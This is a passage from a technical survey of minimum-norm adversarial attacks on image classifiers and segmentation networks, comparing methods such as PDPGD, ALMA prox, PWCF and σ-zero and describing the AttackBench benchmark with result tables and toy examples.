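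On the toy classifier under ℓ2, the minimum of this objective has length 0.2 + λ, so λ must shrink for the perturbation to get close to the true minimum. The attack starts with λ = 0.1 and cuts it by a quarter every 30 iterations. After eight cuts, or 240 iterations, λ is 0.01 and the minimum has length 0.21. This schedule is the same for every image, whereas PDPGD adapts the weight to each image as the attack runs. PDPGD can also start anywhere and cross the boundary in both directions.

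With 900 iterations, the barrier attack changed about half as many pixels as the best competing attack on two ordinary models. Its median ℓ0 perturbation was 6 pixels on MNIST and 39 on CIFAR-10, compared with 11 and 80. Its median ℓ2 perturbations on those models were 1.35 and 0.115, against 1.41 and 0.132 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Carlini and Wagner's attack was better, at 0.660 against 0.726. Nearly all the competing attacks ran with Foolbox's default settings, so tuning might have changed some of these results.

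The barrier attack did much worse than PGD under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Its median perturbation was 0.067 even with 2,500 iterations, about 27 times PGD's 0.0025. Pooladian and colleagues attribute this to poor decision boundaries under that norm. They also found the ℓ0 operator too strict on ImageNet and used ℓ1 instead to get sparse perturbations. Attacking a single ImageNet image took 29 to 76 seconds, depending on the norm.

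They showed that the approach also extends beyond the ℓp norms by using it to minimise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. On colour photographs, this often produced a slight tint over the whole image, because a uniform shift in colour has zero total variation.

### Tests on nine models

Matyasko and Chau compared PDGD and PDPGD with many other attacks, but did not run the barrier attack. They modeled their experiments on Croce and Hein's tests of FAB, using the same three datasets, three kinds of training and five perturbation sizes per model. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset.

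Each run of their attack started from random noise and lasted 500 iterations. After the last restart, they refined the best perturbation for another 500 iterations. For every model and norm, they tried three learning rates with a single restart and kept the best one. They also tuned many of the competing attacks, but used the recommended settings for FAB and a fixed learning rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

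The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models and five sizes, so lower values mean a stronger attack. PGD and FAB had 100 runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 10 on Restricted ImageNet. The specialised attacks in their own column are DAA (a relative of PGD) for ℓ∞, DDN for ℓ2, EAD for ℓ1 and CornerSearch for ℓ0. CornerSearch uses no gradients and samples combinations of the most influential pixels. The one-run averages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from the detailed results in the supplement.

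| Norm, dataset | PGD | FAB | Brendel–Bethge | Specialised | Primal-dual, 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, MNIST | 56.2 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 55.2 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| ℓ∞, Restricted ImageNet | 27.4 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 27.5 | – |
| ℓ2, MNIST | 45.6 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 33.1 |
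| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 |
| ℓ2, Restricted ImageNet | 32.7 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 32.9 | 32.1 | 31.2 | – |
| ℓ1, MNIST | 58.6 | 37.8 | 48.8 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 26.5 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| ℓ1, Restricted ImageNet | 58.9 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – |
| ℓ0, MNIST | 56.1 | – | 58.4 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 40.6 |
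| ℓ0, CIFAR-10 | 35.2 | – | 47.9 | 30.5 | 31.7 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| ℓ0, Restricted ImageNet | 46.6 | – | 46.3 | – | 33.4 | 28.8 | – |

With the most restarts, the primal-dual attacks had the lowest average in 11 of the 12 rows; the exception was ℓ∞ on Restricted ImageNet, where PGD did slightly better. The gains were large for ℓ0 and ℓ1, where the proximal step should help most, and small for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, for example, the lead over FAB was less than one percentage point.

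A single run of a primal-dual attack was best in only three rows, which is still respectable because some competitors had up to a hundred restarts. The primal-dual attacks found smaller perturbations on average than a single run of FAB in 14 of 18 cases. FAB used only 100 iterations per run, though each takes more computation.

The mean perturbation size shows much the same pattern. With all restarts, the primal-dual attacks had the smallest mean in 35 of 36 combinations of model and norm. The exception was the ℓ∞-trained Restricted ImageNet model under ℓ1, where EAD's mean was 40.4 and PDPGD's was 47.9. EAD tried nine penalty weights there, with 1,000 iterations each.

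The most striking improvement was again on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model. PDPGD reduced the mean ℓ1 perturbation from FAB's 3.48 to 2.32, a cut of one third. The paper gives 50%, which is the difference divided by the smaller number. At an ℓ1 size of 5, robust accuracy was 83.9% under 100 runs of PGD, 19.4% under 100 runs of FAB, 18.2% under one run of PDPGD and 3.6% under 100 runs of PDPGD. Under ℓ2, DDN's mean on this model was 1.71 even after 10,000 iterations, while the primal-dual attack reached 1.06, so more iterations evidently do not resolve DDN's difficulty with this model.

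Restarts had a large effect on this model. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5, its robust accuracy fell from 27.7% after one run to 13.0% after ten and 9.0% after a hundred. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model at a size of 0.2, robust accuracy fell only from 42.6% to 41.3%. Croce and Hein had found the same contrast with FAB, so the difficulty seems to come from the MNIST model rather than either attack.

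PDPGD was weak on the smallest ℓ0 perturbations. When an attack could change only one pixel, CornerSearch left the ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 56.5% robust accuracy, while a hundred runs of PDPGD left it with 67.2%. There are few enough single-pixel changes that a direct search can try many of them, an advantage gradient steps don't have. With five pixels, PDPGD was much stronger, leaving 7.1% robust accuracy compared with 27.7% for CornerSearch.

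### What the restarts cost

Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in DDN, FMN and ALMA. But a hundred runs of 500 iterations, plus the refinement, come to 50,500 iterations per image, close to the 54,007 gradients that Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged on MNIST in the 2018 tests of DDN. The best results in the table therefore don't show what the method can do with a few hundred gradients.

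The next table gives total times in seconds for 1,000 images on a Titan V graphics card. The times for PGD and the primal-dual attack are for ℓ2, and the PGD times cover all five perturbation sizes.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 254 | 165 | 3,703 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 328 | 1,327 | 10,942 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3,758 | 15,230 | 36,451 |
| FAB, 100 runs (10 on Restricted ImageNet) | 2,974 | 20,590 | 33,757 |
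| PGD, 100 runs (10 on Restricted ImageNet) | 2,135 | 12,267 | 32,671 |
| Primal-dual, 10 runs (1 on Restricted ImageNet) | 122 | 1,157 | 5,127 |
| Primal-dual, 100 runs (10 on Restricted ImageNet) | 965 | 10,054 | 29,335 |

Matyasko and Chau describe the version with fewer restarts as the fastest attack apart from DeepFool and SparseFool, which are less accurate. This is true on MNIST, where DDN ran for 10,000 iterations, but on the other two datasets DDN ran for 1,000 iterations and was faster. On CIFAR-10, ten runs of the primal-dual attack took seven times as long as DDN and lowered average robust accuracy by 1.7 points more.

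The proximal operator noticeably slowed the ℓ∞ attack, at least in their implementation, though they also call its running time negligible. A hundred runs on MNIST took 1,805 seconds under ℓ∞, 87% more than under ℓ2. On Restricted ImageNet, ten ℓ∞ runs took 38,719 seconds, longer than PGD needed for all five perturbation sizes.

PGD is also better on a small budget. When both attacks ran without restarts, PGD lowered robust accuracy faster at first, and the primal-dual attack overtook it only after computing enough gradients to adjust its weight. The experiments left out ALMA and FMN, the two closest competitors at a few hundred iterations. Later benchmarks tested both alongside PDPGD.

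## 2022–2026: many constraints, general solvers and sparse perturbations

Every attack described so far has one misclassification constraint, because the classifier gives each image one label. A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian, and an attack on its whole output has to change all of those labels. Images in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, are 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so an attack on one of them has about 2.1 million constraints.

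### One multiplier per pixel

Carlini and Wagner's binary search can find one penalty weight, but not two million. DeepFool and FAB project onto an estimate of one decision boundary, which doesn't carry over to segmentation either. In June 2022, Rony and colleagues released ALMA prox, an extension of ALMA that gives each pixel its own multiplier. It minimises

‖δ‖_∞ + Σᵢ P(dᵢ, ρᵢ, μᵢ),

where dᵢ is the logit ratio DLR⁺ at pixel i, and μᵢ and ρᵢ are that pixel's multiplier and penalty parameter.

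The extra multipliers need little computation, because one forward pass gives all the constraint values and one backward pass gives the gradient of the whole sum. Memory is a bigger problem. Computing gradients for a single Cityscapes image takes about 22 GiB with one of the tested networks.

If a pixel keeps its correct label whatever the attack does, its multiplier keeps growing, so even a few such pixels can make the perturbation much larger. Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful once it has changed the labels of 99% of the pixels, so ALMA prox can drop the hardest constraints. At each iteration, it ranks the pixels by dᵢ and leaves out those with the highest values. The share left out rises steadily from zero at the first iteration to 1% at the last, or about 21,000 pixels in a Cityscapes image. The ranking changes during the attack, so a pixel that was left out can return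 to the objective. A separate, fixed mask leaves out pixels that have no true label.

ALMA prox also multiplies all the constraint values by a common factor between 0.1 and 1. The factor grows by about 2% per iteration while fewer than 99% of the pixels are misclassified, and otherwise shrinks by about 2%. This lets the attack strengthen or weaken all the constraints at once, before the millions of multipliers have adjusted.

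The penalty function also needed a small change. ALMA prox starts with ρ = 0.01, where ALMA's penalty P₂ hardly reduces the multiplier of a pixel that is already misclassified. For d = −0.5, the derivative is μ/1.005², or 99% of the old multiplier. Rony and colleagues replaced ρ with max(1, ρ) for these pixels, which gives μ/1.5², or 44%. The attack can then shift to other pixels much sooner.

### A proximal step for the norm and the box together

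Like PDPGD, ALMA prox takes a gradient step on the penalties alone and handles the ℓ∞ norm with a proximal operator. PDPGD applies the operator for the norm and then clips the result to the box, while ALMA prox uses a single operator for the norm and the box together, which generally gives a different point.

For example, the ℓ∞ operator with τ = 0.3 moves (0.6, 0.8) to (0.55, 0.55). If the second input can rise by at most 0.2, clipping afterwards gives (0.55, 0.2), while the joint operator gives (0.3, 0.2). The box already limits the second entry to 0.2, so only the first entry determines the norm, and the joint operator reduces that entry by the full 0.3.

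The joint operator has no simple formula, but computing it requires finding only one unknown, β, the largest change allowed in any entry. For a given β, clipping every entry to the box and to the range from −β to β gives the best point. The objective is then a convex function of β, and ALMA prox minimises it by ternary search. It evaluates the function at two points that divide the current interval into thirds, discards the outer third next to the higher value, and repeats. Finding β to within 0.00001 takes at most 29 rounds and does not require running the network.

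Rony and colleagues also pointed out that PDPGD scales each entry of its gradient steps separately, as Adam does, but doesn't use those scales in its proximal operator. This mismatch can make a method converge to the wrong point, even on a convex problem. On the toy classifier with margin 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, Adam-style scaling would make the steps in both inputs about equal. Under ℓ2, shortening the vector after each step would then lead to (1/7, 1/7), which has length 0.202 instead of the minimum, 0.2. ALMA prox uses the same scales in the gradient step and the proximal operator.

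### Results on segmentation networks

Rony and colleagues tested the attack on Cityscapes and Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset of everyday photographs, with 500 iterations per image. Attacking the Cityscapes validation set took about 24 hours for the largest network. The table shows the median and mean ℓ∞ perturbation for one network, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50, in units of 1/255. A failed attack counts as 255.

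| Attack | Pascal VOC, untargeted | Pascal VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 / 120.93 | 0.37 / 0.43 | 255 / 236.77 | 3.49 / 3.71 |
| PGD, logit ratio | 7.22 / 26.42 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 17.75 / 24.23 | 8.37 / 67.86 |
| DAG | 5.69 / 6.63 | 4.21 / 4.50 | 6.30 / 7.51 | 11.34 / 12.96 |
| FMN | 0.46 / 38.34 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 1.97 / 96.57 | 255 / 254.36 |
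| PDPGD | 0.73 / 1.77 | 0.28 / 0.36 | 1.06 / 2.82 | 14.51 / 14.41 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 1.15 / 1.17 |

DAG, the main earlier attack for segmentation, adds up gradients from the pixels that are still classified correctly until enough of them are wrong, without minimizing the perturbation's size. PGD searched for the smallest successful perturbation budget in 13 steps of 40 iterations each. In the targeted tests, the attack had to make the model label every pixel of a Pascal VOC image as background, or predict a typical street layout for a Cityscapes image.

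ALMA prox has the smallest median and mean in every column. Its advantage is small for the Pascal VOC target, which many pixels match from the start, and largest on Cityscapes. On untargeted Cityscapes attacks, FMN has a low median but a high mean because it failed on about 35% of the images. Rony and colleagues had adapted FMN by averaging the loss over all pixels, so it could not give more weight to the difficult ones. But they gave PDPGD the same masking as ALMA prox, which makes that comparison fairer.

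On a network trained to resist attacks, ALMA prox needed a median perturbation of 0.81/255 for untargeted attacks on Cityscapes, while the next best attack, DAG, needed about 17/255. These results showed that segmentation networks were less robust than earlier work had suggested. Arnab, Miksik and Torr had reported in 2018 that networks kept an overlap score (a measure of how well the predicted regions match the true ones) of around 50% on Cityscapes when every pixel value could change by 1/255. ALMA prox reduced the score to 2.1% with changes of at most 0.55/255.

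Perturbations this small are better evidence about the network than about any practical attack. If the original image has whole 8-bit levels, saving the perturbed image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds away a change of 0.24 levels. Rony and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it applies equally to the other attacks in the comparison.

### Using a general solver

ALMA prox needed a new operator for its particular norm and constraints. General constrained optimisation software avoids this work by accepting almost any objective and constraints. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) introduced PWCF, an attack built around one such program, PyGRANSO. Better-known solvers such as Ipopt and Knitro require smooth functions, which excludes the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and many networks. PyGRANSO only needs a gradient to exist almost everywhere.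 *NCVX* (2022), a paper on PyGRANSO, lists finding the smallest perturbation as one of the solver's applications.

At each iteration, PyGRANSO replaces the objective with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones, then solves this simpler problem to get a direction. It estimates the curvature from how the gradient changes between iterations. A line search tries several step lengths in that direction and picks one that makes enough progress, so the user does not have to choose a step size or schedule.

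The solver was slow when used directly with the limit ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε, because the gradient of the ℓ∞ norm involves only the largest entries, so adjusting a whole image can take many iterations. Liang and colleagues replaced this limit with a separate one for every entry, −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε. They then combined the resulting thousands of constraints into one, which requires the ℓ2 norm of the vector of violations to be zero. Each entry's violation is the amount by which |δᵢ| exceeds ε, or zero if it is within the limit.

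With a limit of 0.1, for example, the perturbation (0.13, 0.14) exceeds it by 0.03 and 0.04, so the folded value is 0.05. This value is zero only when every entry is within its limit, so folding permits the same perturbations as before. Folding adds a kink at zero, but PyGRANSO can handle it. In one ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, only the version with both separate limits and folding finished within ten minutes.

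They also capped the loss just past the decision boundary. Without the cap, the solver could keep making the classifier more wrong while the perturbation stayed over its size limit.

### Knowing when to stop

This first version of PWCF was a fixed-budget attack. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, extended it to the minimum-norm problem, with the distance as the objective and misclassification as a constraint.

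DDN, FMN and ALMA normally run for a set number of iterations, whether or not the search has settled. PyGRANSO stops when the total constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from being stationary are both below chosen tolerances. At a stationary point, no small permitted move would noticeably reduce the objective. If PyGRANSO reaches the iteration limit first, the user knows the result is unfinished and can decide whether to continue.

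Liang and colleagues ran APGD and FAB for longer than AutoAttack does, on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a smaller version of ImageNet. The iteration at which an attack found its best result varied widely between images and often came after AutoAttack's usual limit. Even 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet could be too few. However, this only shows when the last improvement came, not how large it was, and stopping early did little harm if that improvement was tiny.

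A poor local minimum can also pass PyGRANSO's stationarity test, so passing does not show that the perturbation is close to the smallest one. The constraint tolerance can also cause the solver to accept a failed attack. Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01. On the toy classifier, a perturbation of length 0.198 leaves a margin of 0.01, which is within that tolerance even though the classifier is still correct. Users therefore need to check the final prediction separately.

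The solver also needs more computation than the specialised attacks. Liang and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 iterations for the minimum-norm problem, and a line search can need several passes per iteration. Curvature estimates also take memory. The full matrix for a 224 by 224 colour image would have about 23 billion entries, so a solver has to store a compressed version.

For standard norms, the extra computation gained little. The 2022 paper compared PWCF and APGD as fixed-budget attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models, using a different model for each norm and the margin loss for both attacks. At an ℓ2 size of 0.5, PWCF left 81.0% robust accuracy and APGD left 81.1%. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.03, APGD was clearly stronger, leaving 68.0% compared with PWCF's 72.8%. Pooling the successes of both attacks lowered the ℓ∞ figure to 67.1%, though some of that drop may have come from pooling APGD's results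 with two different losses.

PWCF is more useful for distances that have no simple projection. Liang and colleagues tested it with a fixed budget under LPIPS, the distance that ALMA had minimised, on a network trained to resist perceptual attacks. PWCF succeeded on every image while staying within the budget. A specialised penalty method succeeded on 97.0%, and a projection-based method on 38.5%. They also ran PWCF with the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms, but only to show that it could handle them, and did not try to choose meaningful budgets.

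*MiniFool* (2025) also uses a numerical minimiser for the search, but adapts the distance to scientific measurements. It divides the change in each input by that input's measurement uncertainty, then squares and adds the results, so altering an imprecise measurement counts for less. If the second toy input were twice as uncertain as the first, the best perturbation would move from (0.12, 0.16) to about (0.04, 0.22). When the uncertainties are unknown, the result is only a relative robustness score. According to the paper, the minimisation takes more computation than many other attacks.

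### σ-zero: a smooth count of changed entries

ALMA and PWCF both need a distance with a useful gradient, which the ℓ0 count doesn't have. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth function:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A large change contributes almost 1 to the sum, and an unchanged entry contributes 0. For the vector (0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0), the contributions are:

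| Entry | Contribution | Slope at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.996 | |

The true count is 3, but the smooth version almost ignores the entry of 0.01. The slopes matter more for the attack. Gradient descent on this function pushes small changes strongly towards zero and barely affects large ones, whereas gradient descent on the ℓ1 norm pushes all nonzero changes towards zero equally.

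The full objective is

max(m(x + δ), 0) + I(x + δ) + ℓ̂₀(δ)/d,

where m is the margin, I is 1 while the classifier is right and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of entries. The indicator I has no gradient in the attack, but it ensures that every adversarial image has a lower objective than any correctly classified one. The attack also has no penalty weight to find. Once the classifier errs, the first two terms are zero and only the count affects the search.

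Each iteration of σ-zero has four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Step against this gradient with step size η and clip the image to the box.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold to zero.
4. Raise the threshold by 0.01η if the image is adversarial, or lower it by the same amount if it is not.

The step size starts at 1 and decreases along a cosine curve, and the threshold starts at 0.3. The attack keeps the adversarial example with the fewest changed entries.

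The threshold is necessary because gradient steps alone leave many tiny changes. When Cinà and colleagues removed it, the attack changed every entry of the image slightly. Adapting the threshold to each image further reduced the number of changed entries and made the attack less sensitive to its settings. FMN also sets small changes to zero, but it fixes how many entries to keep. σ-zero keeps every change above the threshold, so the number of changed entries can vary freely from one iteration to the next.

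On the toy classifier, the first step leads to (0.75, 1). Both changes are above the threshold and the classifier is wrong, so the threshold rises to 0.31. The gradient now comes only from the smooth count, which has a steeper slope at 0.75 than at 1. After scaling, the second step lowers the first entry by about 1 and the second by about 0.42, giving (−0.25, 0.58). Thresholding sets the first entry to zero, leaving (0, 0.58), which is adversarial and changes only one input. The search has therefore reached the minimum ℓ0 norm in two iterations, even though the remaining change is more than twice as large as it needs to be, because the ℓ0 norm counts changed inputs regardless of the size of the change.

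### σ-zero's results

Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks for up to 1,000 iterations on the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the median number of changed entries. Each pixel in a colour image has three entries, which the attacks could change separately. All the models except the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 were trained for robustness.

| Model | PDPGD | FMN | Brendel–Bethge, default start | Brendel–Bethge, misclassified start | σ-zero |
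|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DDN training | 38 | 29 | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| MNIST, TRADES training | 42 | 24 | 18 | 89 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 63 | 26 | ∞ | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, Augustin | 55 | 33 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein | 75 | 52 | ∞ | 34 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, Jiang | 66 | 34 | ∞ | 22 | 20 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | – | 12 | – | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom | – | 9 | – | 4 | 3 |
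| ImageNet, Hendrycks | – | 25 | – | 14 | 13 |
| ImageNet, Debenedetti | – | 58 | – | 31 | 23 |

An infinite median means that the attack failed on more than half of the images. The default Brendel–Bethge version often failed to find a starting point, succeeding on only 14.7% of images for the Carmon model. When it started from an image that the classifier already got wrong, it succeeded every time and came close to σ-zero on several models. It was much slower, however. On the Hendrycks model, it took 205 seconds per image and σ-zero took 2.8, which makes σ-zero about 74 times as fast. On the Jiang model, it was about 7 times as fast. (The paper gives these differences as 100 and 10.)

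FMN is the attack closest to σ-zero in speed. Both used 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. On the models in the table, σ-zero took 20% to 79% longer per image, but its median number of changed entries was 38% to 67% lower. Pintor and Biggio worked on both attacks, so unfamiliarity with FMN is unlikely to have skewed the comparison.

The other attacks ran with their default settings, which may have put PDPGD at a disadvantage. Scionis and colleagues later replaced PDPGD's usual ℓ0 operator with the one for the fractional ℓ⅔ norm to get sparser perturbations. Their largest set of ℓ0 attacks used 12,000 queries, including 3,200 for PDPGD and 8,500 for σ-zero. Only 900 of the σ-zero queries went to its basic run. The rest went to random restarts and runs aimed at particular classes, so a single run evidently misses some of the smallest perturbations.

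Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that are given a limit on the number of changed entries in advance, stopping σ-zero as soon as it met the same limit. σ-zero had the highest or joint highest success rate in 14 of 18 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in all eight on ImageNet. A variant of Sparse-PGD beat it at all three limits on the Jiang model, and Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, beat it once on MNIST. It lost these four tests by at most two percentage points each, though Cinà and colleagues count only one loss in 18 comparisons.

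### New ℓ1 projections in 2026

FMN's ℓ1 version projects onto the norm limit and then clips to the box, which can leave part of the allowed norm unused. If the second toy input can rise by at most 0.2 and the norm limit is 0.267, this order turns the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) into (0.033, 0.2), where the margin is still 0.1. An exact projection onto both constraints gives (0.067, 0.2), which reaches the decision boundary.

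Scionis and colleagues use this exact projection in the ℓ1 version of APGDmin, their minimum-norm form of APGD. The ℓ1 version also replaces the ordinary gradient step with one that changes only some entries, using just the signs of their gradients.

Shirian and colleagues added a cap on the change to any one entry, and their results revealed a weakness in ordinary ℓ1 attacks. An uncapped attack can use every perturbation that meets the cap, so adding the cap can't make a perfect attack stronger. Yet on an ImageNet vision transformer, the ℓ1 version of APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.25% when no entry could change by more than 4/255. The uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples within its own budget on at least 3.75% of the images. A cap may therefore help an attack search even when the evaluation doesn't require one.

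Scionis and colleagues tested their sets of attacks against AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks. With 12,000 queries per image, the new sets left the same or lower robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual perturbation size on all 13 models under ℓ2, on 10 under ℓ1 and on 5 under ℓ∞. On average, robust accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with the new sets than with AutoAttack under ℓ2 and 0.6 lower under ℓ1, but 0.2 higher under ℓ∞. AutoAttack averaged at most about 7,000 queries per image on each model, but each run covers only one perturbation size. These tests compare whole sets, so they do not show how much APGDmin alone contributed.

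A minimum-norm comparison of two defences can also stop early. More queries can only shrink the perturbations an attack has found, so they can only lower a model's measured robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues give an example where one model looked less robust after 4,000 queries per image than another did after 12,000, at every ℓ∞ perturbation size. Further queries on the weaker model could not have reversed the order. However, all the attacks in these sets need gradients, so they may badly overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients or has non-differentiable steps.

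## Comparing the attacks on equal terms

Nearly every attack described so far beat its rivals in the paper that introduced it. These results can all be accurate because the papers attacked different networks, gave the competing attacks different settings and measured computation in different units. In April 2024, Cinà and colleagues released AttackBench, a benchmark that tests every attack on the same images and networks, with the same limit on computation. Its rankings resolve some of the disagreements, but they depend heavily on one unusual network and on details of the code.

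### What one iteration takes

Papers often compare attacks after the same number of iterations, but one attack's iteration can take several times as much computation as another's.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Extra work per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 1 | 1 | Rescale the perturbation |
| FAB, full | 2 | 1 per class (10 on CIFAR-10) | Two projections onto a flat boundary inside the box |
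| FAB, targeted | 2 per target class | 1 per target class | The same two projections for each target |
| FMN | 1 | 1 | Project onto the norm limit |
| ALMA | 1 | 1 | Compute the distance and its gradient, update the multiplier |
| PDPGD | 1 | 1 | Apply the proximal operator, update the weight |

In their tests of ALMA, Rony and colleagues counted 2,001 forward and 10,000 backward passes for 1,000 iterations of FAB on CIFAR-10. The same number of iterations of DDN, FMN or ALMA took 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, about a sixth of FAB's total. On ImageNet they used targeted FAB, which took 18,010 forward and 9,000 backward passes. These counts are consistent with 1,000 iterations for each of nine target classes.

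Comparing attacks by passes instead of iterations can reverse their ranking. After 100 iterations on CIFAR-10, FAB's median ℓ2 perturbation, averaged over three models, was 0.41 and FMN's was 0.43, but FAB had used 1,201 passes and FMN only 200. With 2,000 passes FMN reached 0.40, while FAB was still at 0.41 after 12,001. On ImageNet, FAB was ahead of ALMA after 100 iterations, at 0.35 against 0.38, but it had used 2,710 passes. ALMA also reached 0.35 with 2,000 passes.

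Adding forward and backward passes assumes that they take about the same time. AttackBench's timings roughly support this. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, DDN's 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes took 262 seconds, and FAB's 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes took 270 seconds.

Pass counts also leave out the extra work listed in the last column of the table. This work rarely matters on large networks, although PDPGD took 22% longer than FMN on ImageNet under ℓ∞ with almost the same number of passes. On a small network, it can take up most of the running time. PDPGD took 8.5 seconds under ℓ∞ on the smallest CIFAR-10 network in AttackBench, compared with 2.8 seconds for PGD, which made more passes.

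### Other reasons the papers disagree

Some teams tuned the attacks and others did not. Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 settings for each competitor, and Pintor and colleagues kept the best of many runs for every image. But Rony and colleagues used one starting distance for each distance measure and one averaging coefficient for each number of iterations. Tuning helps attacks that are sensitive to their settings, while testing with fixed settings favours attacks with good defaults. Even ALMA's fixed settings needed some prior knowledge, because the recommended starting distance is about a tenth of the expected perturbation size.

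Restarts have a similar effect. An attack that keeps its best result from a hundred runs will do at least as well as a single run, but it uses a hundred times the computation. Restarts help much more on Madry and colleagues' MNIST model than on ordinary CIFAR-10 models, so testing heavily on the MNIST model favours attacks with many restarts. DDN also did worst on this model.

How failures are counted also affects the comparison. In the DDN tests, the mean left out failed images, while the median counted each failure as the distance to a grey image. The method of averaging over models matters too. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues reported a success rate of about 40% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but this is a geometric mean over four models, which one low rate can pull far below the ordinary average. The attack succeeded only 3% of the time on one model. If it had succeeded every time on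 the other three, the ordinary average would be about 76% and the geometric mean about 42%.

Finally, a comparison depends on how well each attack is implemented. Rony and colleagues left out the Brendel–Bethge attack because its official implementations kept crashing. They also compared ALMA with PerC-AL, an earlier attack for the CIEDE2000 colour distance, and ALMA won easily. They then found that PerC-AL's code computed both the distance and its gradient wrongly, so ALMA's lead may be weak evidence about the methods themselves.

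### How AttackBench works

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. The implementations came from the original authors' code and six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, Adversarial Library (AdvLib), the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), TorchAttacks and DeepRobust.

They first classified the attacks by their components:

- whether the attack has a fixed budget or minimises the norm, and which norms it supports
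- the loss
- the starting point
- how it turns the gradient into a direction
- the optimiser that applies the step
- the schedule for the step size

Described this way, many attacks turn out to be close relatives, such as DDN and FMN, or Carlini and Wagner's attack and ALMA.

Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. This is enough for 1,000 iterations of DDN, FMN, ALMA or PDPGD, but only about 180 of AdvLib's version of FAB. AttackBench enforces the limit without changing the attack's code. It wraps the network in a program that counts passes and, after the limit, returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient. The wrapper also records the best adversarial example from the whole run, which helps implementations that return only their last one.

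All attacks are untargeted, and all but Carlini and Wagner's use their default settings. That attack's defaults would far exceed 2,000 passes, so the researchers shortened its search for the penalty weight.

The tests cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The five CIFAR-10 networks are:

- an undefended Wide ResNet
- a network with a certified defence by Zhang and colleagues
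- an adversarially trained network by Stutz and colleagues, designed to hold up against unfamiliar attacks
- a network by Xiao and colleagues, whose unusual activation function masks gradients
- an adversarially trained network by Wang and colleagues

The four ImageNet networks are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models. The comparison includes no MNIST networks, so the rankings leave out the model that was hardest for DDN to attack.

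### The optimality score

AttackBench's score compares robust-accuracy curves instead of medians. Let A be the area under a network's robust-accuracy curve for one attack, from a perturbation size of 0 up to ε₀. Let A\* be the same area using the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. The limit ε₀ is the smallest size at which those best perturbations have broken every image. With ρ for the accuracy on unperturbed images, the local optimality of the attack is

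(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*).

An attack that matches the best known perturbation on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The global optimality is the average of this score over the networks, which Cinà and colleagues report as a percentage.

The formula is easier to follow image by image. If an attack needs a perturbation of size d, the image adds ε₀ − d to the attack's credit, or nothing if d is ε₀ or more. The score is the attack's total credit divided by the credit for the best known perturbations. Suppose three attacks run on three images that the network classifies correctly:

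| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Total credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4 | 2.8 + 1.6 + 0 = 4.4 | 88 |
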